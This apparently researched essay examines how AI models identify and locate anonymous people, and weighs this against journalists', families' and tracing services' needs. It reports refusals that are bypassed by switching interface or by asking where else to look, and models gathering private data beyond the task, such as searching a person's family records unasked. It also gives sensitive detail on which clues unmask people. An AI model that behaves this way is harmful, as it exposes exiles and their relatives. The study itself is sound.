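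Removing or falsifying more details in a text makes people harder to identify but does not fully protect them. Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had identified. Average accuracy on this easier set was 75.1% without the defences. Automatically masking the remaining names of people, places and organisations reduced it only to 62.0%, because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of time. Replacing true details with false ones reduced it to 34.2%, but some models detected the conflicting details, treated them as transcription errors and still gave the right name.

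### Recognising a writer from one text

A model may be able to identify a writer without biographical clues if it was trained on enough of their other writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search and no list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published those reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

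On Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent comments. The rate was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year and 2% for people with none. The researchers also showed the model each username alone and had it rate how familiar the person was. It recognised almost nobody it rated as completely unfamiliar. The experiment suggests that an unsigned statement could lead a reader to the writer's regular account. A username is not a legal name, but the account may contain much more information about the writer.

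When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and highly confident. Claude Opus 5.5, its predecessor in the tests, came out less than two months earlier and named 17% of the Reddit commenters.

People who have published a lot under their own names are the most exposed. A columnist who wrote for a newspaper at home for ten years and now writes anonymously from abroad can delete the old columns, but existing models will already have learned from them. Having an AI rewrite the new text gives partial protection. After rewriting, Opus 5.5 identified 10% of Reddit commenters, down from 17%. For a small set of private reviews, the share identified fell from about 41% to 15%. The experiments do not show how well identification or rewriting works for someone who writes mainly in Uyghur or Tigrinya, languages with far less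 text online.

### Anthropic's tests of finding people

Anthropic published its evaluation in September 2026, alongside the misuse report that described the surveillance of exiles. The evaluation tested parts of the work of a "targeter", an intelligence analyst who identifies and locates people.

In one test, models read invented posts by members of protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The models had to decide which accounts belonged to the same person, and whether each person was a target, a close associate of a target, or irrelevant. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easier tasks but fell behind when the people in the scenario were more careful.

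A typical task contained 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read them, whereas Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. No analyst attempted the tasks, so there is no comparison of accuracy. The invented posts were also repetitive, and Anthropic regards the scores as a way to compare models, not as a measure of how they would perform on real people.

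In another test, models had to work out where 1,697 people lived from one week of each person's real tweets, taken from an old research collection. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked searches for the exact words of a post. Anthropic also tested models on single photographs, without web search.

| Model | Median error for a home, from a week of tweets | Median error for a photo |
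|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | 37.0 km |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | 47.2 km |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 km | 181 km |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km | 385 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | 384 km |
| Comparison | 727 km, by always guessing New York City | 151 km, for top GeoGuessr players |

The only human baseline is for photos. Anthropic concludes that its best models are approaching superhuman performance on outdoor photos, which is plausible, but the players and the models took different tests. The GeoGuessr players could look and move around in street scenes, while the models got one still picture from a photo-sharing site.

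More capable models did far better than the others with photos, but only slightly better with text. Anyone with a good open-weight model already has most of the ability to identify people from text. Anthropic suspects that the search restrictions limited the best models, and that their lead would grow if they could search freely and build up a file on someone over several rounds.

An error of 20 km usually means the right metropolitan area. At least one model reliably placed 135 people, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had explicitly mentioned a place, such as a hall of residence or a street. Another 17 revealed where they lived through slang or references to local radio stations, transit lines or sports teams, and Anthropic attributes the other 23 mostly to luck. These people were not trying to hide and had posted for only a week, so the 8% figure could be too high for a careful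 exile and too low for someone with years of posts.

The models also regularly tried to identify people when asked only to locate them. One person had posted in memory of a grandmother and included her surname. Two models used the surname to search family records, which led them to the family's metropolitan area, about 90 km from the person's own home. An assistant looking for one person can thus collect information about that person's family without being asked to.

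### When the models refused

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested how the wording of a request affects a model. It used pairs of small tables, one with identified records and one with anonymous records. Each table described ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers changed only the request between tests. The ranges below cover three kinds of clue, with 20 pairs of tables for each.

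| Request | GPT-5 found the match | GPT-5 refused | Claude 4.5 found the match | Claude 4.5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis, such as what drives customer spending | 0–25% | Never | 70–80% | Never |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 80–90% | 0–10% | 85–100% | 5–10% |
| Find a particular, specified person | 65–95% | 5–25% | 95–100% | Never |

GPT-5 refused most often, in five of 20 attempts (25%), when the request specified a person and the clues were places and times. With the same clues but no specified person, it never refused. The researchers suggest that combining a specified person with places and times resembled tracking somebody. If they are right, the model was responding to a feature that matters for exiles, but the difference is only five refusals. Claude 4.5 almost never refused, and it usually revealed the match even when the user had only wanted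 a business analysis.

How people access a model can matter as much as which model they use. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface that developers build on. The leading models refused fewer than 2% of all requests through that interface. A refusal rate measured in one product is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

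Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar inconsistency in *Profiling for Pennies*, where they asked models to compile files on 30 consenting computer scientists. Given a name and an employer, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 70% of the time without web search and never with search and reasoning switched on. Some of the models that declined without search may have had nothing to report. But Gemini's own "deep research" agent refused all 30 requests, while the researchers' system, running on the same Gemini model, was refused in only 3% of cases.

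That system collected about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. Human experts found 15, all correct, in roughly the same time. Chen and colleagues chose academics because they leave unusually good public records, so the system would probably find less about most refugees.

The researchers who ran the Hacker News tests doubt that refusals can prevent this kind of identification, because each step resembles ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same difficulty in the misuse cases they reported.

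### Withholding the name

An operator can also instruct a model not to identify people. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on the same 143 interviews they had used to test other defences. Average accuracy across the 12 configurations fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. These figures are not comparable with the best scores of 47% to 48% on all 822 interviews, because at least one configuration had already solved each of the 143.

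Results for individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 95.1% to zero. Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half of the interviewees, and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better than before.

Even when a model obeyed, it did not always withhold the information. In 989 of the 1,716 attempts, the answer named nobody. In 37% of those, the model had already found the interviewee's name during its search, and in 58% the answer still described the person in detail. One such answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, gave two institutions and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship, which was enough for anyone to finish the search.

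Two models with the same score can therefore give a requester very different amounts of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored zero under the instruction, but Gemini had the right name in its search results for 62% of the interviews and described its evidence nearly every time it withheld a name. Terra retrieved the name for 18% and usually returned an empty answer. If a product shows its sources or keeps a log of its searches, the requester may be able to read the name there.

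*PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 cases and found that they widely acquired private information outside the scope of their tasks. Agents that completed more tasks tended to acquire more of it. A test that examines only an agent's final answer will miss private information the agent acquired along the way.

Such instructions can also interfere with legitimate work. In the experiments with paired tables, a privacy instruction reduced Claude 4.5's success at finding a specified person from 98% to 3%, but its score on the accompanying task also fell, from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's task score fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.82. Both this instruction and Wen and Li's were against re-identification in general, so the results don't show whether a model can tell a dangerous search from a harmless one.

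### False matches

Almost all these studies began with a person whom the system could in principle find. Real searches often cover large numbers of people unconnected to the account, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

Suppose an officer has a list of 10,000 people who might own an anonymous account, and one of them does. A system compares the account with each person. It has a 50% chance of flagging the real owner and a 0.1% chance of flagging anybody else. On average it will flag 9,999 × 0.001, or about 10, wrong people, and 0.5 right ones. The chance that a flagged person is the owner is therefore 0.5 divided by 10.5, or about 5%. An officer who hears only that the system clears 99.9% of people who don't own the account could easily believe that a flagged person is very likely the owner.

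*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives a more general formula for systems that return one best match or none:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches in which the right person is among the candidates, T is the chance of finding that person, M is the chance of choosing someone else, and F is the chance of naming someone when the right person is absent. When π is small, F accounts for most wrong identifications. With π at one in 10,000, T at 50%, F at 0.1% and M at zero, precision is again about 5%.

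The researchers report that their system could reach 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, while finding only 9% of the people. By their formula, that requires a false match rate (F) of about one in a million. They tested 5,000 accounts with no match, which is too few to measure a rate that low. Even if none of the 5,000 produced a false match, F could be as high as 0.06%, in which case fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

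Independent evidence improves the odds quickly. If the officer knows another fact that is true of the owner but only 1 in 100 of the others, the expected number of wrong people falls from 10 to 0.1, and a remaining candidate is the owner about 83% of the time. The fact has to be new, though. If a model flagged somebody because they are a nurse in the right city, confirming their job and city adds nothing.

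Models don't reliably withhold an answer when their confidence is low. In Wen and Li's main experiment, when the right person appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose them, it named the wrong person 82% of the time.

A list on which 95% of the names are wrong can still be valuable to a security service. It narrows 10,000 people to about ten, few enough to question or watch, and has a 50% chance of including the owner. A security service also risks much less by acting on every name than a newspaper would. A newspaper that named the wrong person would have to publish a correction and might face a lawsuit, so it has reason to check first.

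A model's mistakes harm the people it wrongly flags. They are likely to resemble the person an officer is looking for, so they will often belong to the same minority, come from the same town or work in the same profession. Some may never have written a political post. Police might question their parents or refuse to renew their passports, and they may never find out that a model confused them with somebody else. Even if they do, they have no obvious way to prove that they don't own an anonymous account.

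## Journalists, families and others with good reasons to search

Reporters, war-crimes investigators and families of missing people also ask where someone took a photo or who appears in it. An assistant that refused all such requests would turn them away along with the security services. Long before chatbots existed, many of these searchers had rules about whom they could look for and what they could pass on. Their practice suggests they can often do without a living person's current address, the answer that would endanger an exile most.

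### Investigations that depended on a place or a face

In July 2018 a video spread online of men in uniform leading away two women and two small children and shooting them. Cameroon's government called it fake. BBC Africa Eye, an investigative team, matched the outline of a mountain ridge in the background to the terrain near Zelevet, a village in the far north of Cameroon. The team used buildings and shadows to date the killings to spring 2015, and also identified three of the soldiers. In 2020 a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

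Similar methods have exposed abuse of refugees. In *They Fired on Us Like Rain* (2023), Human Rights Watch accused Saudi border guards of killing at least hundreds of Ethiopian migrants and asylum-seekers trying to cross from Yemen. Its researchers interviewed 38 Ethiopians who had attempted the crossing and compared their accounts with satellite images and more than 350 videos and photos. Saudi Arabia rejected the accusation. Few outsiders can reach that border, so working out where the videos came from was one of the only ways to test what survivors said.

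Some investigations require reporters to find refugees. In 2023 *The New York Times* obtained footage of masked men on the Greek island of Lesbos taking twelve people, including a baby, to a boat. The Greek coastguard then left them on a raft at sea. Reporters verified the footage and found eleven of the twelve in a Turkish detention centre, where they confirmed what had happened. If a reporter had asked an AI assistant to help find those people, the request would have sounded much like one from a pursuer.

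All these teams worked without today's AI models, so they could have investigated even if AI assistants had refused to help. Refusals mainly hold back work that people don't have time to do themselves. In the ICRC's *Balancing risks and opportunities*, Hannah Grigg of the Syria Justice and Accountability Center, which documents crimes in Syria, says the center holds over a million videos. At ten minutes per video, one person working full-time would need more than 80 years to go through them.

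An answer that names only the city may be no more useful to these investigators than a refusal, because they often know the general area already and need the exact spot. Bellingcat gave chatbots the name of the city in its first trials for this reason.

### The Berkeley Protocol and the decision to publish

The main standard for such work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published with the University of California, Berkeley. It covers investigations of war crimes, human rights violations and other breaches of international law. Investigators should collect information only if they can state a purpose that justifies it, need the information for that purpose, and keep the amount in proportion to what it will achieve. Investigators with a video of a shooting could therefore establish where it happened and who fired,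 but could not justify compiling a file on every bystander, even if their software could name them all.

Investigators should also plan their search, assess the risks, preserve what they find in a form a court can trust, and verify it. An assistant's guess about a location is therefore only a lead. Chatbots sometimes confidently name the wrong place, and a court would want to see the visible details, such as a ridge or shop sign, that prove the location.

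Under the Protocol, investigators should also protect the digital, physical and psychosocial safety of other people as well as their own. RESET's *The Berkeley Protocol is Setting International Standards for Digital Open Source Investigations* points out that this includes citizens and activists who take risks to document abuses. These people can be hard to protect because a video can reveal where it was filmed from. If a reporter works out exactly where police beat a group of asylum-seekers, the camera angle may also reveal which balcony the witness filmed from, and the police could use that to find the witness's address as easily as the reporter could.

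Repeating public information can also do harm. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* warns that an investigation can make sensitive information public or amplify it. A post that forty people have seen may be fairly safe until a broadcaster shows it to four million. "Just because you can, doesn't mean you should" is the general principle in The Engine Room's *Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook* (2022), a guide for human rights researchers.

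Newsrooms have different aims from courts, and PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that reporters need their own protocol. Until one exists, editors can turn to general codes of ethics. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, tells its members that legal access to information differs from an ethical justification for publishing it.

An editor deciding whether to print a location can first ask whether the story would fail without it. The BBC had to name the place in Cameroon because the government denied that the killings had happened as shown, and by then the victims had been dead for three years. A report on a shelter for women who fled forced marriage needs to name the country and explain its laws, but it can leave out the street. An editor can also print only the district, or wait until a witness has moved. A reporter may therefore need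 a precise answer that the newspaper will never publish. The assistant has to rely on the reporter to keep that answer private, though it can't confirm that the requester is a reporter.

### How the Red Cross and Red Crescent look for someone

Red Cross tracing goes back to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, when families learned of captured relatives from lists of prisoners. Today the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) coordinates the work, and 191 national societies search in their own countries. Together they form the Family Links Network.

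A search begins when somebody contacts the Red Cross or Red Crescent in the country where they now live. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, the service is free and open to people living in a country without legal status, but they must be looking for a member of their own family. Friends and people acting for someone else cannot open a case. The German Red Cross's *Questions and answers on finding relatives who are missing worldwide* also excludes people who lost contact through a family dispute, who need documents for a divorce or inheritance, or who are looking for a former partner in a case of child abduction.

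Next, a caseworker interviews the enquirer. According to the British Red Cross' *Finding missing family*, the caseworker asks about the relative and where they might be, assesses whether the service can look for them, and fills in a tracing and consent form with the enquirer. The American Red Cross' *Tracing Pre-Interview Guide* (2025) encourages people to recall as much as they can about the last time they saw or heard from the relative. These details help the search, and they probably also make it harder for a stranger to pose as a relative.

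The caseworker then sends the request to the society in the country where the person may be, which evaluates each request individually. The Netherlands Red Cross says staff there may ask around at the last known address, contact the local authorities, or hand out posters at a market. In Germany they may use residents' registers. The ICRC's *Searching for the Missing, Reconnecting Families and Respecting the Dead* (2026) also lists visits to refugee camps, detention centres, hospitals, morgues and cemeteries. Searches can take months or years, and many never succeed.

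The number of people registered as missing with the network grew from about 284,000 at the end of 2024, according to the ICRC (2025), to more than 505,000 in 2025, according to the Luxembourg Red Cross' *International Day of the Disappeared* (2026). In 2025 the network registered 227,378 new cases and located 37,100 people, about one for every six new cases. The ICRC separately reported that it received 178,329 new requests that year, established the fate or whereabouts of 28,693 people, and was still looking for 409,855 people at the end of December. More than 42,000 of those still missing were children when they disappeared.

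Only about one in ten of the people the network located in 2025 returned to their families. Some had presumably died, and others could not or did not want to travel. Many more families received news or stayed in touch through more than 1.5 million phone calls and 77,088 written messages. The ICRC also offers pre-printed messages such as "safe and well", which a son can use to tell his mother he is alive without revealing where he is.

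### Asking the person who is found

Nobody can ask missing people for permission before looking for them. PrepareCenter's *Restoring Family Links*, a guide for staff who work with migrants, therefore advises searching on a legal basis other than consent. The Restoring Family Links network generally relies on the public interest of its humanitarian work. If staff find the person alive, they can ask what that person wants.

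The ICRC tells families that it has to respect a relative's decision not to be in contact. The American Red Cross asks enquirers for permission to give their details to the relative, who can then choose whether to call, so the enquirer has to disclose something first.

The network's data rules offer less protection than this practice suggests. Under the Red Cross and Red Crescent Family Links Network's *Code of Conduct on Data Protection* (2024), staff usually presume that disclosing a person's data to a relative is in the person's best interest, and they grant the request unless they have sufficient reason to believe otherwise. They should ask the person "where possible" whether they object. The wording doesn't make clear whether this applies to every adult or mainly to children and people in vulnerable situations. The code also tells staff not to transfer data if that is likely to harm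 the person.

Missing People, a British charity, is stricter and never gives a searching relative the lost person's contact details without that person's explicit consent. The charity's *How we trace and find your family member* describes how partners such as the data company LexisNexis forward a letter to the person. The letter invites them to phone a helpline and talk in confidence about how they feel about contact, and the family doesn't have to be told where it was sent.

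Some commercial searchers have a similar procedure. The Association of British Investigators' *ABI Data Protection Code of Conduct* includes an example of obtaining consent to share information in a tracing case. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, records its approval of that code in *The Association of British Investigators Limited UK GDPR Code of Conduct* (2024). If such a rule had required Michael McMahon, the private investigator in the New Jersey case, to ask the man in hiding first, McMahon would not have had an address to sell.

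The difference between these rules matters most when nobody can reach the person being sought. A presumption in favour of disclosure allows a mother to learn which prison holds her son before he has been able to sign a consent form. In 2025 the ICRC made 7,074 calls to tell families where a detained relative was. Treating silence as a refusal is safer for an exile in hiding.

### Face matching and other AI

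Trace the Face, the network's public photo service, shows pictures of the people searching instead of the missing person. Relatives state whom they are looking for, such as a sister or a father. According to the ICRC's *How does trace the face works?*, names and all other details stay private. Someone who recognises the face can contact the network. The ICRC's *Do you have information?* says staff will contact respondents before sharing their information with the person in the photo.

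A dangerous relative would therefore have to show their own face and would learn nothing unless somebody chose to answer. But exiles who post a photo on the website take a risk, because police in the country they fled can see it.

The ICRC has tested face recognition to automate part of this matching. As a safeguard, it compared faces only within its own database, so a match could connect two people already known to the network but could not lead a user to a stranger's Instagram account. An assistant with web search has no such limit unless its developer builds one.

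The ICRC also has a tool that searches for missing people's names across several databases and allows for different spellings, such as Mohammed and Muhammad. An ICRC employee interviewed in Devex's *An inside look at ICRC's AI exploration* credits the tool with reuniting many people. More recently, the ICRC has reported that AI visual recognition is being used to identify missing civilians.

The ICRC is wary of storing biometric data, such as fingerprints. It adopted a policy on this in August 2019, which Hayes and Marelli (2023) explain in *Regulating Biometrics*. A stored biometric makes a person permanently identifiable, and the ICRC recognises that the people it helps may not want that. Swissinfo reports that the ICRC does not keep biometrics in a database, so it cannot use them to check whether it has registered somebody twice.

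This caution is sensible because the information a tracing service collects to reunite families includes much of what a persecuting state would want, and it can be stolen. In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that hackers had entered servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families.

Experts at a symposium the ICRC helped organise in June 2025 were also concerned about poorly validated models, bias and criminal misuse. A false match could lead a family to bury a stranger or stop looking for a son who is still alive.

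### When the relative is the danger

A man can prove that he is a woman's father and still be the person she fled. She may have left to escape a forced marriage or violence at home, and he could answer every question in a tracing interview truthfully. PrepareCenter warns that traffickers are sometimes parents or other relatives. It advises staff to consider a victim's relationship to the offender, and any dependence on them, before starting a search. The Hungarian Red Cross does not accept a case if the sought person deliberately broke off contact, but staff may not know that she did, and her father can say that they were separated on the journey.

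A loving relative can be dangerous too if officials pressure them, as they pressured the elderly father in the New Jersey case. A parent in that position may sincerely ask for an address while a police officer is in the next room.

When a father is looking for his daughter, a service that asks her first doesn't have to judge whether he is violent. It passes her his message, and she decides whether to reply, since she knows him. This takes some extra time if he is harmless, but it keeps her address from him if he is violent. Staff follow the same steps in either case, so they don't have to accuse anyone.

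Even so, this arrangement can expose her. If the service reports that she wants no contact, her father learns that she is alive, and perhaps which country she is in. Posters at a market may alert people who know both of them. Her husband may open the letter. Someone may lure her to a meeting with a message that her mother is dying. The network's code does allow staff to reject a request to delete data if they suspect that someone forced the person to make it.

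The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's code, *Restoring Family Links*, explains that tracing services sometimes send key data about a missing person to public authorities. This would be dangerous if the person had fled those authorities. The code requires staff to consider the security situation, respect for human rights and the safety of the people concerned before making a risky transfer.

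An AI assistant can't provide all of this by itself, because it can't find the daughter, pass on a message and wait for her answer. It can tell a family which office to contact, help them prepare for the interview and draft or translate a message. This help may serve a brother separated by war better than a guess at an address, since the network can send someone to knock on the door.

A referral will not help everyone, however. The tracing service does not look for friends, or for the birth parents of adopted people. The British Red Cross's *International Family Tracing Service information sheet* mentions significant waits for an appointment at most offices. If an assistant refuses to help a refugee find the friend who crossed the Sahara with him, the refugee may have no similar service to turn to.

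### Lawyers, rescuers, exiles and police

An asylum lawyer usually has to prove something about the past, such as that soldiers burned a client's village or that the client attended a demonstration. Working out where the client's old photos were taken can support such a claim, and the client can agree to it. The British Red Cross does not write letters for asylum cases and warns against relying on its tracing information in legal proceedings. It reserves its limited resources for people looking for relatives, partly because searching can endanger staff in conflict zones. Lawyers therefore need other evidence, and an assistant that refused to locate any photo would deprive refugees of some of it. If a lawyer needs a witness who has also fled, the lawyer can use a message to ask the witness to come forward.

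Rescuers at sea quickly need a living person's current position. Alarm Phone, a volunteer hotline, takes calls from boats in distress and passes their positions to coastguards. The people on board have asked to be found, unlike an exile whom a stranger wants to locate. But they may not want their position passed to a coastguard that would take them back to the country they are escaping.

Other searchers try to identify migrants who have died, and can compare remains with dental records, DNA or personal belongings. In 2025 the ICRC supported the recovery of 631 sets of remains. EuroMed Rights (2025) cautions that a focus on forensic identification, including new AI tools, can obscure the families' part in the search. EuroMed Rights (2026) also asks that such technologies be used to help establish the truth, not to control or criminalise people on the move. A face-matching system that could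 identify a drowned man might also identify his brother trying to cross a border.

An exile who asks what strangers could learn from her posts is both the person asking and the person being sought. She needs a detailed answer because she can't remove clues she doesn't know about. But an officer could paste in the same posts and claim to be her. If she says where she took a picture and asks what reveals the location, the assistant doesn't have to name the place, though an officer could ask the same question to test a guess.

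Police often have a legitimate need for someone's address, for example to arrest a suspect or check on a person in danger, and they have formal ways to get it. The UK government's *Victim information request code of practice* (2026) sets out duties for officials who ask another organisation for information about someone who is or may be a victim. An organisation that receives such a request, or a warrant, knows who is asking and can have a lawyer examine the document. A chatbot can't reliably do either. A chatbot's refusal therefore hinders honest police less than it hinders a family, because a detective can still go to a phone company or a court.

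| Searcher | Usually needs | Seldom needs | When a current location matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters and human rights investigators | The place and date of an event, and who was responsible | A victim's or witness's home address | When they have to reach somebody for an interview |
| Families | Proof of life, or a way to pass on a message | An address the relative has not agreed to share | When the relative is detained, injured or a young child |
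| Asylum lawyers | Evidence of past events and conditions in a country | The addresses of other exiles | When a witness agrees to meet |
| Rescuers | The position of people who have asked for help | Their names or political history | Always, until they are safe |
| People identifying the dead | A name, and a family to inform | The relatives' exact address, if a message can reach them | Rarely |
| Exiles checking their own exposure | The clues in their own posts | Information about anyone else | They already know it |
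| Police with a lawful warrant | A suspect's or victim's address | An answer from a chatbot, since they have formal channels | Often |

### When a state calls the sought person a criminal

An officer of a persecuting state can paste a genuine warrant into a conversation. The warrant shows that a court issued an order, but not that the court was independent or the charge true. A government can also put an innocent person's name on an Interpol notice, or prosecute a real theft mainly because the thief is a dissident.

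Refugee law doesn't protect everyone who flees. Fear of an ordinary prosecution does not by itself make someone a refugee, and the 1951 Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to consider that they committed grave crimes, such as war crimes. Officials and courts decide these questions after hearing from the person who fled and examining the evidence, while an assistant has heard only from the person searching.

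A state with a legitimate case can ask the country where the suspect lives for help, and in many countries a judge will examine any extradition request. An assistant that withholds an address delays such a state, but it may also prevent a persecuting state from bypassing the judge. The argument is weaker where the two countries don't cooperate or the host's courts are corrupt, because some real offenders will escape justice. Even so, it is hard to see how a chatbot could distinguish those offenders from people fleeing persecution.

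Some people who have fled are dangerous, and other exiles may recognise them. Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel, received asylum in Germany in 2014. Anwar al-Bunni, a Syrian human rights lawyer who had also fled, recognised him in Berlin and later helped prosecutors find witnesses. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz convicted Raslan of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life in prison.

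A rule against identifying anyone who had fled would have protected Raslan along with the people he had abused. But Germany had given him asylum and knew where he lived, so the investigators needed evidence of what he had done in Damascus, not an assistant's help finding his home.

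## Weighing when to answer, limit or refuse

A tracing caseworker can interview a family and ask the missing relative before sharing any information. An AI assistant has to reply within seconds, usually based on the request alone. AI companies publish rules about personal information, but these leave much of the decision open when the person being sought may have fled persecution.

### What the companies' rules cover

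Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone who uses Claude, including developers who build products on it. Users may not track a person's location, movements, online activity or associations without consent, even by analysing data already collected, or build or improve tools for such surveillance. They also may not identify or locate people from anonymous activity, or compile dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target".

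According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, and they draw on misuse the company saw over the past year, including surveillance. The policy still doesn't mention dissidents, activists or refugees, which is consistent with Freedom House's advice not to list victims.

The rule on unmasking depends on the requester's purpose, which Claude usually can't see. Read literally, the rule on tracking could stop a sister from having Claude search her missing brother's old posts for signs of where he went, because he can't give the consent it depends on. The policy exempts journalism that serves no prohibited purpose, but it doesn't name families, human rights investigators or asylum lawyers. It also lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to the public mission and legal powers of some government customers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

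OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave instructions to the model itself, while a usage policy mainly tells users what they may not do. The October 2025 edition told the model to withhold people's private or sensitive details, even those already on the internet. For public figures, the model could give information that was generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one example, the model gives the office number of Toronto's mayor, declines to give her personal number, and offers to help the user reach her through official channels. The edition also said that OpenAI's models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance.

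One exception that matters for exiles let users have the model translate, summarise, classify or reformat material they had supplied, even if it contained private information. OpenAI's example is turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The company reasoned that the model adds very little risk because the user already has the material. That holds for a short directory, but much less for the mass of tweets that an Iranian unit gave to Claude, because the unit had the tweets and lacked only the labour to read them. The exception did not allow the model to infer missing content, so it would not cover naming the owner of an anonymous account.

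OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current edition, published on 29 October 2026 and organised around five values. Two are relevant here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Someone a stranger is trying to find is clearly affected, even though they are not part of the conversation.

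In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the current edition philosophically and practically similar to the previous one, so the 2025 privacy rule probably still describes what OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The October 2025 edition had the same weakness on this subject, since none of the examples in its privacy section involved a photo, an anonymous account or a person in hiding.

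Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's 2025 privacy rule specifies how precisely a model may identify where a photo was taken, what to do when one person's details expose a relative, or how to refuse without revealing what the model has found.

### A photo that moves from friends to the police

The same fact can be harmless if one person has it and dangerous if another does, so classifying information as "private" or "public" isn't enough to settle these questions. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Judging whether it fits requires asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

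Suppose a woman photographs six friends at a rally outside an embassy and shares the picture in a group chat with forty members. A month later the picture is in a police file in the country they left.

| | In the group chat | In the police file |
|---|---|---|
| About whom | Six friends | The same six people |
| Sender | A friend who was there | An informant, or software that copied the chat |
| Recipient | Forty people who know them | Officers of the state they fled |
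| Kind of information | Who came, and what the weather was like | Political views, associates and country of residence |
| Terms | Members keep it among themselves | Officers may use it against the marchers' families |

The picture is the same, but the second flow breaks every expectation under which the woman shared it. An assistant that names the six faces turns a photo of a crowd into a list of suspects, which no one in the group chat posted.

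Contextual integrity is less decisive when breaking a norm does good. Soldiers who film a killing for their comrades don't expect a reporter to see the video, but few people would think the reporter should respect that expectation. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a departure from the norms is presumed wrong unless the new flow of information serves important values better than the old one did. Judging that requires some estimate of the good and harm that will follow.

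The theory has already shaped work on photo location. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, use three disclosure levels: nothing as precise as a country, a country or city, and a named site or address. The right level depends on what the picture shows, however the user words the request. A model can give a precise location for a public landmark but not for a private home. One benefit is that users can't get a more precise answer by telling a moving story.

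For exiles, though, the picture alone isn't enough to decide how to respond. A provincial war memorial in a selfie is a public landmark, but naming it tells a pursuer where the person has been. The middle level combines country and city, although a government may need only the country to request an arrest. A burnt-out farmhouse is somebody's home, but its location may be key to investigating who burnt it.

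### When the information is already public

The effort of getting a public record used to protect the person it described, as Justin Sherman (2026) argues in *Dear Chatbots*, an essay for the US privacy organisation EPIC. To get a paper record from a filing cabinet, a stranger has to know roughly where someone lives, go to a government building, fill in forms and perhaps wait. Once a data broker has put the record online, the stranger needs little more than a name and a few dollars. Sherman uses this example to answer an objection many people would make, that a photo on an open account is public and so its owner has no claim over where it goes next.

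The argument from aggregation goes further, because combining harmless facts can reveal something that no single fact does. A choir's concert programme gives a soprano's full name, a hospital newsletter mentions her ward, and a running club posts her time from the same park at nine every Sunday morning. Each organisation had a good reason to publish, but a stranger could combine their pages to work out where and when to find her. The Spokesman-Review, in a report on US agencies that buy personal data, quotes Anthropic's warning that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

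Defenders of open answers reply that search engines offer the same material anyway. Sherman concedes that a violent person could find a data broker through a search engine, and puts the main blame on the brokers. The reply is convincing for a single listed fact, such as the office number on a staff page, because refusing to repeat it protects nobody. It is much weaker for assembled facts, because an assistant takes over the work of reading, translating and comparing pages that a traditional search engine leaves to the user. Search products with a built-in model now do some of this work too, which is a good reason to hold them to the same rule.

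Refusing does less good if the assistant then tells the requester where to look. Sherman found that Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all declined to give a home address when first asked. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find one. Gemini named several people-search websites, while ChatGPT described such services in general terms and named ten only after another question.

Refusing also achieves less when a competitor answers. Sherman cites a test by the technology site Futurism, in which xAI's assistant Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. But if every company decided its own refusals were pointless because others would answer, no assistant would refuse.

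### One reply for everyone who sends the same message

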